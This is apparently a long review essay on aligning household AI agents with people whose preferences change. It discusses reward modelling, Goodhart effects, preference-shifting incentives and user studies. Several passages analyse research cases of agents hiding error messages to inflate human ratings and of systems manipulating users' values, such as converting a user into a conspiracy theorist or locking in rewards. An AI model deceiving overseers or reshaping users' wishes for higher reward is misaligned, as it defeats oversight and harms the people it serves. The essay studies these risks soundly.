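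MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles the advantage in reinforcement learning, which is the value of an action minus the value of the agent's usual behaviour in that situation. Praise should therefore fade as a good habit becomes normal. Their algorithm, COACH, uses feedback in this way. They used it to train a small wheeled robot in five behaviours, each in under two minutes. The trainer was one of the researchers, so the experiment was more a test of the algorithm than of ordinary users.

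They also tested TAMER, an older algorithm that ignores this effect and treats feedback as samples of a fixed reward. After many quick rewards, the robot learned to stay still near a ball. A single further reward for staying then made it drive off, because that reward was smaller than the earlier total and lowered the robot's estimate of the reward for staying. In the old man's flat, a similar agent might stop giving a morning reminder because he had stopped thanking it.

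The advantage model doesn't fit the dog data perfectly either. For a dog that always took the mediocre route, that route is neither better nor worse than usual, so its advantage is zero, but the workers rated it −18.3. They seem to have judged the dog partly against its past and partly against what they wanted from it. The experiment also measured only deliberate ratings, and groans and pulse rates may not follow the same pattern.

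### What the person cannot see

A home agent does much of its work while people are asleep or out. Lang and colleagues studied what happens when a person judges an agent after seeing only part of what it has done. In their model, the person forms a belief about what really happened and rates the expected value under that belief. Standard training from human feedback then favours the policy whose results look best to that person.

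They prove that when this policy differs from the truly best one, it has at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes people overestimate its performance more than the best policy would. In overjustification, it gives up some performance to stop people underestimating it. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same view. In their software installation examples, one agent can hide error messages, and training favours this if the user rarely suspects it. Another fills the log with unwanted details because a sceptical user would take a short log to mean that it had skipped the job.

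Telling the learning software exactly what the person saw and believed sometimes solves this, but sometimes the feedback still lacks the necessary information. For example, the old man might wake to a warm room and think it equally likely that the heating ran all night or that the room was cold until five. If a warm night is worth 4 to him and a cold one −2, he rates the morning at the average, 1. He would give the same rating if the values were 1 and 1, or −2 and 4, so feedback on even a million warm mornings would not show which pair was right.

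In the general rule given by Lang and colleagues, the true values are a list *G* and the person's beliefs are a matrix **B**. Feedback depends only on the product **B***G*, so it can't reveal any change to *G* that leaves the product the same. If the structure of the task rules out every such change, the ambiguity disappears, and small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. In four small tests with simulated people, software that accounted for the partial view found the best policy in three, while standard training found it in none.

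The agent's thermometer would record the cold night, but the agent wouldn't know what the man thought of it. It could easily find out by showing him the temperature curve at breakfast.

### Optimising an incomplete list

Even accurate feedback may cover only some of what a person needs. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this for incomplete goals.

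In their model the world has *L* attributes that a person values, and the agent's proxy includes only *J* of them, with *J* smaller than *L*. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. The agent improves the proxy step by step, as far as the limits allow. Then, for any level of wellbeing one cares to name, the agent will eventually push the person below it, however it optimises, under two conditions:

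- Any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or bad for the person. This typically holds when each further gain in an attribute is worth less relative to what it costs.
- At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough to do that much harm.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. For illustration, let revenue and engagement start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four reach 5. The system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two have dropped to 0, which lowers the total to 14.1.

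An engineer who stopped measuring this system at its peak would have judged it a success. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds conditions under which a proxy can be catastrophic even though the agent cares about every attribute that people care about. In one of its examples, the proxy ranks highest the state that people rank lowest. As optimisation gets stronger, the probabilities of different states first fluctuate, then concentrate entirely on that worst state.

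Neither result predicts how soon the harm comes. Designers can still make use of the second of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions. An agent that controls a man's films, heating, lights and shopping can do far more to weaken his legs than one that controls only his reading lamp, so the danger of an incomplete proxy grows with the agent's physical reach.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. In the first, the agent holds constant every attribute missing from the proxy, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to arrange when those attributes are unknown. In the second, the person reviews the world at regular intervals and gives the agent a new proxy made of whatever matters most then. This guarantees improvement as long as the agent wastes no resources, the world changes slowly between reviews, and some attributes still matter more than others.

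The second remedy is the best formal support for the view that continued interaction keeps an agent aligned. But the person in the proof sees the whole state of the world, knows what matters in it, and deliberately issues a new goal. In everyday interaction, the agent may hear only a groan, and it can't tell from that which attribute to add.

### Three ways to end an evening

A small example combines these problems. At eleven o'clock, an agent can switch off the screen, play one last episode, or leave autoplay on. Each action has an average approval from the user and a sleep benefit that the bed's sensors measure. The numbers are invented.

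| Action | Approval | Sleep benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Screen off | −1 | 3 |
| One episode | 2 | 1 |
| Autoplay | 3 | −2 |

Suppose first that the agent learns from approval alone, and that single readings vary with a standard deviation of 2. After four evenings of each action, autoplay has about a 76 per cent chance of showing higher average approval than one episode. After a hundred evenings of each, the chance is above 99.9 per cent. More data reduces the noise, so the agent becomes more likely to favour autoplay, even though it is the worst action for sleep.

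Now add the sensors, and let the agent combine the two columns with a weight *w* on sleep, between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − *w*) × approval + *w* × sleep benefit.

The scores are −1 + 4*w* for screen off, 2 − *w* for one episode and 3 − 5*w* for autoplay. Autoplay scores highest when *w* is below 0.25, one episode when *w* is between 0.25 and 0.6, and screen off when *w* is above 0.6.

Without the sensors, the agent would never learn that autoplay reduces sleep, but the sensors measure only the sleep column, not *w*. The cut-offs also depend on the unit. If the sensor reported sleep in numbers twice as large, the cut-offs would move to about 0.14 and 0.43. An engineer who picks a scale and leaves *w* at its default has therefore made a decision about this person's life, probably without noticing.

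The agent could try to infer the weight *w* from the user's choices. A user who knew the figures and regularly chose one episode over autoplay would show a weight above 0.25. But if the user chooses autoplay out of habit, the inferred weight will be too low. The user's choices may also imply different weights at breakfast and at midnight.

An assistance game handles this better than a fixed formula. An agent that considered every weight *w* from 0 to 1 equally likely would play one episode, with an expected score of 1.5. If it could learn the true weight before acting, its expected score would rise to about 2.0. That difference is a good reason to ask the user during the day and show them the sleep figures. Their answer would be explicit feedback, which Liu and Chen hoped to do without.

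### Whether preferences are the right target

The calculation assumes that a correct *w* exists, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that one always does. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which models people as maximisers of a utility function and defines alignment as satisfying their preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews 94 alignment papers and finds that most likewise rely on preferences instead of defining values.

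Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object partly to the structure of a single utility function, which cannot represent cases where a person neither prefers one option nor considers the two equal. This can happen when the options are good in very different ways. Their example is a choice between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom. If someone is in this position when choosing between an evening with a favourite series and a good night's sleep, the agent will still find a value for *w*, but it won't describe that person's preferences.

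They also argue that preferences are products of deeper values and reasons. Somebody may choose the series because she and her late husband used to watch it, or because she's too tired to find the remote. These reasons can lead to different choices on another evening, but a record of her choices doesn't distinguish them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) similarly objects that training from human feedback treats a deep moral commitment and a passing taste the same way. A position paper, *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), goes further and rejects aggregated preferences as a target even when they are coherent, arguing that they often lead societies into dysfunction.

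A defender of assistance games could fairly reply that nothing in the mathematics limits θ to momentary wants. It could describe health, loyalty to a husband's memory or the wish to be someone who goes to bed on time, and a richer model of the person could infer these. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept that learning a reward is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade one value against another. They also discuss, as a partial solution, targeting informed preferences instead of actual ones, meaning what a person would want with better knowledge and more thought. For the video-watcher, that would be the choice made after seeing a month of sleep records.

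The reply works when the agent has incomplete knowledge of a person whose needs are settled, but less well when the needs themselves are unsettled, because the game defines θ as fixed from the start.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a general assistant with an ideal of a good assistant that the people it affects would agree on. Such an assistant would treat the preferences it learns as information, admit when it is unsure, ask the user to make hard choices, and respect the values behind a request. On the evening in question, it would show the woman her sleep figures, say that the choice is hers, and then do as she asked. This seems right for a competent adult, but somebody still has to decide when concern about a choice's effects should override respect for it, and a daughter, a doctor and the woman herself might draw that line in different places.

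Informed preferences most clearly fail as a guide to needs when what someone wants changes for reasons other than better information. People adapt to what is available to them, and can come to want what an addictive environment offers. The agent can also cause such a change, so *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats satisfying expressed preferences as too weak a test of alignment.

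## Theory of agents that change the people they learn from

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that what a person cares about stays fixed, and work out what an agent trained in the usual ways would do.

### People whose judgements can change

An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that moves between states, chooses an action in each and collects a reward. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. It has these parts:

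- a set of states of the world, *s*;
- a set of actions for the agent, *a*;
- a set of cognitive states, θ, each covering whatever affects the person's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- a transition rule, *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), which gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state;
- a reward function, *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), for each cognitive state.

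The agent influences the person through the transition rule, which makes the person's next cognitive state depend on the agent's action. Each reward function can also rate events that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, the old man fresh from a walk can judge whether the agent should nag him when he is slumped in his chair, and he can disagree with that judgment once he is in the chair.

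A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. Designers then have to decide which of those reward functions count before they can call any policy the best.

Carroll and colleagues argue that a single reward function that treats mood as one more fact about the world usually scores each moment by the mood of that moment. An engineer who uses one to avoid this problem has therefore already chosen whose judgement counts, and the paper's main example shows how that choice can go wrong.

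### The conspiracy theorist and the personal trainer

In the example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state or stays in it. His ratings depend on which Bob gives them:

| Who rates | System does nothing | System shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
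| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the designers add up the ratings as Bob gives them. Over *H* steps, doing nothing earns 10*H*. Constant influence costs 100 at the first step, when Bob still objects, and earns 100 at each of the remaining *H* − 1 steps:

−100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100(*H* − 2).

Over two steps, influencing Bob yields 0 and inaction yields 20. Over three steps, influencing him yields 100 and inaction yields 30. Converting him is therefore the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps, although he strongly opposes it at the start.

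If natural Bob gave a much worse rating because he had a long future at stake, the converted Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and the two would outbid each other forever. Defending the sum on the grounds that the converted Bob really is happier assumes that both Bobs use the same scale. A second example from Carroll and colleagues makes that assumption look doubtful. A person's ordinary self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self rates them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction. Yet over two steps, inaction earns 5 + 5 = 10, while influence followed by inaction earns 0 + 25 = 25. The agent therefore chooses influence against both selves' preference, only because the influenced self gives higher ratings.

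The same numbers can also describe a case where influence seems welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once energised, she rates it at 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people who would condemn converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana, but the two cases have identical states, transitions and rewards, so no rule that uses only these can treat them differently.

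This is a serious problem for an agent that learns from daily reactions. The old man's walk reminders are like Diana's nudges, since he resents them until he is outdoors. If he reacted the same way to a stream of conspiracy videos, the agent would need something other than his reactions to distinguish the two, such as his doctor or a rule about what home agents may promote.

### Reward lock-in

A designer could try to remove the incentive by having the system learn the person's values once and optimise for them from then on. If Bob is in his natural state on the first day, this works and the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system's best policy is to show him conspiracies for as long as it runs. If he returns to his natural state, the system will turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They adapt the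 term from discussions of "value lock-in", which concern whole societies rather than one person using one system.

Asking Bob again every month may not help, because he will sincerely ask for more of the same.

Carroll and colleagues also imagine lock-in in a version of Overcooked, the cooking game in which Liu and Chen tested FaGeL. Here the human player has favourite jobs and comes to enjoy a job more by doing it. Suppose she likes only delivering soup. If she put one onion in a pot, she would raise the team's score and start to enjoy handling onions. An agent that optimises her initial preferences has a reason to keep her away from the onions. An agent that optimises her enjoyment as she goes has a reason to make her like onions, because each soup needs three onions but only one plate, which gives an onion-lover more to enjoy. It could block the plates until her preference changes. Nobody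 ran this version, but tests like FaGeL's could easily measure how the human player's favourite job changes as well as the score.

An agent that optimises for a person's initial values can cause the person to lose those values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as one would make him hate being a poet. An agent that optimises for his original ambition encourages him to start writing and then keeps him writing, although he now rates every step at −10.

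### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts, including real-time reward and initial reward, and find a fault in each.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Often rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, about everything | Ignores all earlier objections |
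| Initial reward | The person at the start, about everything | Locks in first values and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the agent | Gives up on improving on that course and can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the agent may not alter how they change | Often permits little except inaction |
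| Myopic reward | The person now, about the next step only | Still allows quick forms of influence and makes the agent less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody must choose, and serving that version can push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

Several familiar training methods resemble one of these notions. TAMER, in which a person gives a robot feedback as it acts, is closest to real-time reward, as are recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement. The usual way of training language models from human ratings resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it. Final reward is the most permissive of the eight notions. It makes converting Bob worthwhile even over a single step, since only the converted Bob gives a rating.

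Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy qualifies if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as having no agent. Among these, the agent picks a policy to which no alternative is better for one version of the person without being worse for another. Their example is Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the present Taylor all consider staying stuck the worst outcome. The agent may therefore encourage either career.

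The rule also protects Bob, but it forbids nudging Diana because her tired self objects. Constrained real-time reward is similarly restrictive. Carroll and colleagues rated it favourable or nearly favourable in all five of their main test cases, and in each one it left things as they would have been by default. This is a serious drawback for a home agent, as it would rule out the encouragement that the old man's doctor wants.

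The comparison assumes that designers know every version of the person and how each one arises. Real designers would have to estimate this from data. The examples are also small and invented, so they prove that each notion can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it would fail in a home. The proposals that compare the agent with inaction must also define inaction clearly, which is hard for a system that runs someone's heating.

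### Why a shorter planning horizon helps only in part

Converting Bob wasn't worthwhile over two steps, so an obvious remedy is to train agents over short horizons. This does remove some kinds of influence. If changing someone's tastes takes thirty steps, an agent trained over ten steps can't do it in the time it has. Other kinds remain possible but stop being worthwhile, because the agent would lose reward early and never collect the later gain.

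However strongly a person objects to being changed at first, higher reward after the change will outweigh the early loss if the horizon is long enough. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases with a finite number of states, no randomness and one irreversible change in the person. If the average real-time reward per step is higher after the change than the best average available without it, then causing the change is the best policy for every sufficiently long horizon.

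A short horizon can also hide harm from the agent. Clickbait gets an immediate click but leaves the user disillusioned with the service. An agent that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead will avoid it because of the later loss. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a recommender that can plan far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also be able to discover how to form addictive habits.

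Some forms of influence give an agent more total reward than inaction only over medium horizons. In one worked example, inaction yields a reward of 1 at every step. Influence yields −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time. After five steps, influence has a total reward of 4 and inaction has 5. Influence is ahead from step 6, at 10 against 6, through step 15, but falls behind at step 16, at 15 against 16. Testing only horizons of 5 and 20 steps would therefore miss the incentive to influence people.

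It can also be hard to tell what an agent's horizon is. Suppose a recommender picks one video at a time, choosing the one with the highest predicted watching time for the whole session, and engineers regularly retrain the predictor on the resulting sessions. Each round of retraining improves the policy a little by accounting for what happens later in the session. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, the process converges on the policy a long-sighted planner would have chosen. They add that the effect may be weaker in practice because real predictions are often poor and users change for other reasons. Still, a home agent that chooses one action each evening could have a horizon of a month if it chooses by the predicted effect on satisfaction over the month.

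### Incentives that ordinary training hides

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) produced a similar effect in simulations. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by the learner's own behaviour. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions, but also by making its users more predictable, either by changing their tastes or by driving unpredictable users away. A household agent could lose users in a similar way. If the old man stopped talking to the agent and his grandchild didn't, the agent would then learn mostly from the grandchild.

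Such a shift isn't always harmful. A good collision alarm changes its own data by making collisions rarer, which is what its designers want.

To find out when a learner exploits the shift, Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner able to detect the incentive should act on it. In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the right guess for both is zero. A learner that guesses above 0.5 for one of them shapes its future data, because the other number becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but can reduce the error later.

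The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the present round but lowers the score in the next by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −½. The engineers instruct the learner to maximize only its score in the present round, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as failure because the learner is giving up points now to improve its own later rounds.

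Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests, but many failed once Krueger and colleagues added meta-learning, in which an outer program improves the learning process itself. They mainly used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. Each learner still optimises only the present round, but one that happens to cooperate for a while scores well as a result and gets copied. The outer program thus selects for long-term influence even though nobody has changed the reward. Failures were more common with large populations and short intervals between replacements.

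Some learners failed even when the outer program compared them after every round, so a longer view can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a correlation also plays a part. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated a moment ago, so cooperation tends to occur alongside the good conditions that earlier cooperation created. To check this, they ran Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, without the outer program. It settled on cooperation in 10 of 30 runs when they specially chose its starting conditions, and otherwise always defected.

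Their mitigation, context swapping, moves learners between several copies of the environment, so that when one learner makes an investment, a different learner gets the benefit. In the unit tests this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary learners. With ten learners and the shortest interval, however, up to 20 per cent of moves were still cooperative.

Context swapping did not work in a larger simulation of news recommendation, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Simulated readers grow more interested in whatever topic the system shows them, and they return more often if they like it. Population-based training raised accuracy sooner, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce these changes. The copies of the readership that learners are swapped between become less alike over time, so behaviour that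 suits one copy may not suit the next. Because Krueger and colleagues built the influence on readers into the simulation, the result can show which training methods exploit such influence, but experiments are needed to test whether real people change in this way.

Companies could easily create an outer program of this kind by accident. For example, a firm might lease home agents to 10,000 households, compare variants every six months and install the best-rated one everywhere. Each variant may plan only for the current evening, but if one makes people sedentary and content, it will get high ratings and the firm will install it in every home. To use context swapping, the firm would have to move each variant to a new household before its influence on people could raise its ratings, but an agent that keeps moving can't get to know anyone.

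### Having an incentive, being able to act on it, and learning to

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. Carroll and colleagues also consider whether the learner is able to exert the influence, since some influence is impossible within a given horizon.

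In the old man's flat, the agent has an incentive to keep him sitting still if he would give higher ratings after a winter of it. Whether it can do this depends on what it controls, and whether it learns to depends on its training and on how well it predicts him. In the news simulation, only recommenders with an accuracy above 60 per cent had the extra influence on readers.

If an agent doesn't change its users in a trial, that is therefore only weak evidence that its successor won't. The next version might have control of the television, a better model of the user or a new outer program, and any of these could reveal an existing incentive to change users.

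An agent can also influence people without any such incentive. One that only minimises heating bills might leave the old man under a blanket all evening, and he might grow used to it. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that hiding an incentive doesn't prevent such side effects. Designers can penalise influence directly, but they must then decide which influence to penalise.

### When influence is legitimate

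Teachers, doctors and friends change what people want, so a ban on influence would also forbid much that is beneficial. Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to separate acceptable changes from unacceptable ones, and Carroll and colleagues relate many of these proposals to their eight notions of alignment.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines adaptive preferences, which people form without intending to, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The old man who prefers his armchair after a winter in it may have done the same, and one could argue that his new preference deserves less weight. But adaptation is often healthy. If an accident had ended his walks for good, learning to love chess would be a sensible response, and nobody should try to talk him out of it. Someone who would discount the armchair preference can reply that what matters is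 why the options narrowed, and that the old man lost his walks because an agent dimmed the lights, not because he was injured. This distinction seems right to me, but an agent can apply it only if it keeps a record of its own part in narrowing the options.

Parfit raised the deeper difficulty that people can assess their lives only from a particular moment, not from outside time. Under one theory he discussed, it is rational to act on one's present aims without giving special weight to future ones. This theory resembles initial reward and has the same problem with the unhappy poet. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise that takes a weighted average of what a person's different selves want. Carroll and colleagues consider this real progress but doubt that anyone knows how to set the weights. People who reset the weights at each decision may also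 abandon plans halfway.

L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein argue that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Diana's case passes this test, but so does Bob's, because he is delighted to have learned about the conspiracies. Pettigrew therefore asks for agreement both before and after the nudge, and ParetoUD extends his condition to long sequences of actions. The extended condition excludes Bob's conversion, but it also excludes Diana's exercise.

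The test would be better if it required the later endorsement to be informed. The agent could show the old man that it dimmed the lights every afternoon in November and ask whether he approves. He might well be annoyed, which the agent could not have learned from his pulse. This works best against influence that depends on concealment, and less well when the influence has changed the standards by which the person judges. Bob, for example, could read a full log of his conversion and still be grateful for it.

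Consent in advance would allow some of the good cases. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that rule and order fast food. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people enforce rules on themselves, often with outside help, and an artificial assistant could be an unusually firm enforcer. But it can enforce Alice's rule only if she can't switch it off, which conflicts with the main safety argument for assistance games. A reasonable compromise might be a delay, with the assistant asking her to confirm the change the next morning and then obeying her decision.

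All these tests measure what people approve of, but not directly how the change came about. A man might give up meat because he heard a good argument or because his agent stopped listing it among the dinner options, and be equally satisfied either way. DR-MDPs have the same gap because their reward functions rate the agent's actions but can't directly rate the change from one set of values to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding a way to do so.

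*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an agent should follow legitimate changes in moral preferences, such as those that come from deliberating over all the information presented, and may ignore others. The right training method depends on why a person's answers changed. Training can give more weight to recent answers if the person has reconsidered, but it should be robust to noise if the answers vary at random. An agent that confuses the two cases will either ignore a considered change of mind or adapt to a temporary mood.

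### When the person and the model adapt to each other

*Constructive Alignment* points out that satisfied preferences cannot show whether an agent respects people's agency or gains compliance by shaping what they want. It recommends that alignment researchers borrow from economics, political science and decision theory, which already have formal models of layered and changing preferences.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of agent can look alike. Suppose a new user wants six walks a week and the agent's factory setting suggests none. Each month the agent closes half the gap between its suggestions and her wishes, while her wishes move a tenth of the way towards its suggestions. The two converge on five walks a week. From then on the agent's suggestions match her preferences and a survey would detect no problem, but the factory setting has permanently reduced the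 number of walks she wants from six to five.

On these assumptions, the faster the agent learns, the more it protects her. If it closed only a tenth of the gap each month, she and the agent would meet at three walks. If it never learned, she would eventually drift to none, which is the "steamrolling" that Kuehn and colleagues fear from frozen agents.

But the agent in this model only follows her changing wishes. It doesn't plan, and it gains nothing when her habits change. An agent with Bob's reward structure would use its knowledge of how her wishes change to choose suggestions that steer her toward the wishes that produce the highest ratings. Predicting her more accurately would help it do this.

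## Experiments with robots and people

The speeds in that model are invented. Experiments can measure how quickly embodied agents actually learn what people want and how quickly people adapt to the machines around them. Most of the recent experiments measure only the agent's learning.

### Following instructions in a simulated playroom

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes the first attempt by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group to build agents that could handle ordinary requests from people. The agents controlled simulated robots in computer-generated rooms full of toys and furniture, where they could move around, pick things up and exchange messages.

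The group would have preferred to train the agents while people interacted with them, but considered this impractical. An agent learns from feedback only if the feedback varies with what the agent does. If an inexperienced agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a person has to watch about 1,000 attempts to see a success they can praise. A good-or-bad rating carries at most 1 bit of information, when both ratings are equally likely. At one success in 1,000 it carries about 0.011 bits, so a rating can be nearly ninety times as informative once the agent succeeds half the time.

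The group therefore began with imitation. Pairs of people played 610,608 short games in the rooms, lasting 55 seconds on average. One player, the setter, received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something in the room" and made up an instruction to fit it. The other, the solver, tried to carry it out. The agents learned to copy the players, then practised with another trained agent in the human's place. People judged the agents by watching videos and by interacting with them. Agents trained with this practice and some extra training objectives did better than agents trained only to copy.

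The participants were real people, but the wish behind each instruction came from a prompt and lasted two minutes at most. Even so, the recording could fail to show what a person meant. In one game, a setter who had been looking at a red toy aeroplane typed "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver lifted a blue keyboard, which was also next to the table. The group counted this as a success, and it did match the wording of the instruction. But the setter had presumably meant the aeroplane, and an agent that learned from the recording would get no sign of the mistake.

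Human feedback became worth collecting once the agents were competent. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) recorded people giving instructions to such agents in a simulated world. Annotators then marked when an agent got closer to its goal or further from it. A model learned to predict these marks, and its predictions became the reward for further training. The agents improved on every measure, including the judgement of people who interacted with them live. This is good evidence that training on human judgements can make an embodied agent follow instructions better, but the annotators weren't judging whether the instructions were good for the people who gave them.

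*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which people and robots explained themselves to each other. Participants commanded a team of simulated robot scouts in an exploration game. The scouts had to balance several goals, such as finishing quickly and covering more ground, but only the commander knew how much each goal mattered. The scouts proposed moves, explained their reasons, and used the commander's responses to revise their estimate of those priorities. The researchers measured how well each side understood the other and found that robots and people could reach a shared understanding during the game.

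The result fits the theory of assistance games, in which a person who deliberately teaches the robot is far more informative than one who ignores it. It is weaker evidence about alignment with human needs, because a commander with foolish priorities would have ended up with scouts that understood those priorities very well.

### Preferences that change on schedule

A home agent also has to notice when a user's preferences change. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, tested an agent that keeps written notes on each user. If a request is ambiguous and the notes don't help, the agent asks a question before acting. If the user corrects it afterwards, it revises the notes.

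The users were 40 characters played by a language model. In each phase, every character made 30 requests, such as asking for a favourite drink, in a simulated home or office. Liang and colleagues gave the characters odd preferences so that common sense would not be enough. After a round of learning and a test, the researchers swapped every character's preferences for new ones, let the agent learn again, and ran a second test. The agent had no feedback in either test.

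| Agent | Success in first test (%) | Success after the swap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 |
| Asks questions before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 |
| Accepts corrections after acting | 67.9 | 68.3 |
| Does both | 70.5 | 68.8 |

After the swap, the agent that only asked questions did worse than the one with no memory. Once its notes contained an answer, it detected no ambiguity and stopped asking. Similarly, in the off-switch game, an agent that has become sure of its model of a person has less reason to consult them. But in a second set of tests, on simulated online shopping, the agent that only asked questions did better than the one without memory after the swap, reaching 56.0 per cent compared with 27.0 per cent.

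Corrections solved most of the problem, but the recovery was less complete than it looks in the table. The agent without memory improved from 32.3 to 44.8 per cent, so the new preferences were apparently easier to guess. The full system's advantage over that agent fell from 38.2 to 24.0 percentage points.

Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on how many mistakes such an agent should make. Suppose there are *T* requests, preferences change at most *K* times, and a fraction γ of the requests is ambiguous. Before each ambiguous request, the agent asks *k* questions, each of which divides the remaining possibilities evenly among *m* answers. Up to a constant factor, the expected number of mistakes is then at most

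*K* + γ*T* / *m*ᵏ.

With 1,000 requests, 200 of them ambiguous, five changes of preference, and two four-way questions for each ambiguous request, the total is 5 + 200/16, or about 18 mistakes.

The proof assumes that the user corrects the agent's first mistake after every change, so it fails if someone drinks the wrong tea out of politeness. It also treats *K* as something the agent cannot influence. The experiment does the same, because the researchers decided when preferences changed and what they became. Neither can therefore show whether the agent has changed what the user wants. The right action is also always the one the character wants, so a sleepy user who has switched from tea to coffee should get coffee, even at bedtime.

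Lim, Li and Stein (2026), in *AdaHome*, were as concerned about an agent that changes too readily. Their smart-home assistant runs on a small language model inside the home. When a user says something vague, such as "I want to relax", it looks up as many as ten similar requests from the past and calculates the probability that the user wants a given device on:

*P* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = (similarity)³ × e^(−0.1 × days since the request).

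Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if the device was on in the version the user confirmed or corrected, and 0 if it was off. A memory's weight halves in about seven days.

Suppose the old man has long asked to relax every evening, always in the same words and with the lamp on, and that the lookup returns the last ten evenings. If he wants the lamp off one evening, the probability of "on" is still 85 per cent the next day. After four dark evenings in a row, it drops to 48 per cent, and the assistant starts leaving the lamp off. He may have come to like the dark, or he may have had a migraine on those four days. The formula gives the same result in both cases, though he can correct the assistant when he recovers.

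Lim and colleagues tested the assistant on 30 sequences of eight requests, which they wrote themselves without involving real users. The assistant repeated a stable preference correctly 87.5 per cent of the time and returned to the old preference after a temporary change in 80 per cent of cases. It adapted to every lasting change, after 2.6 requests on average. A more common design, which adds relevant past requests to the model's prompt, repeated stable preferences correctly 52.5 per cent of the time, returned to the old preference in 10 per cent of cases and adapted to 30 per cent of lasting changes.

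The gap between the two designs is large, but the perfect score may overstate the true success rate. If the 30 sequences were split evenly among the three patterns, the score means ten successes out of ten, which is compatible with a true rate of about 70 per cent. Lim and colleagues mention the risk of adapting too much to short-term behaviour and call for long studies with users.

### What demonstrations, ratings, brain signals and corrections reveal

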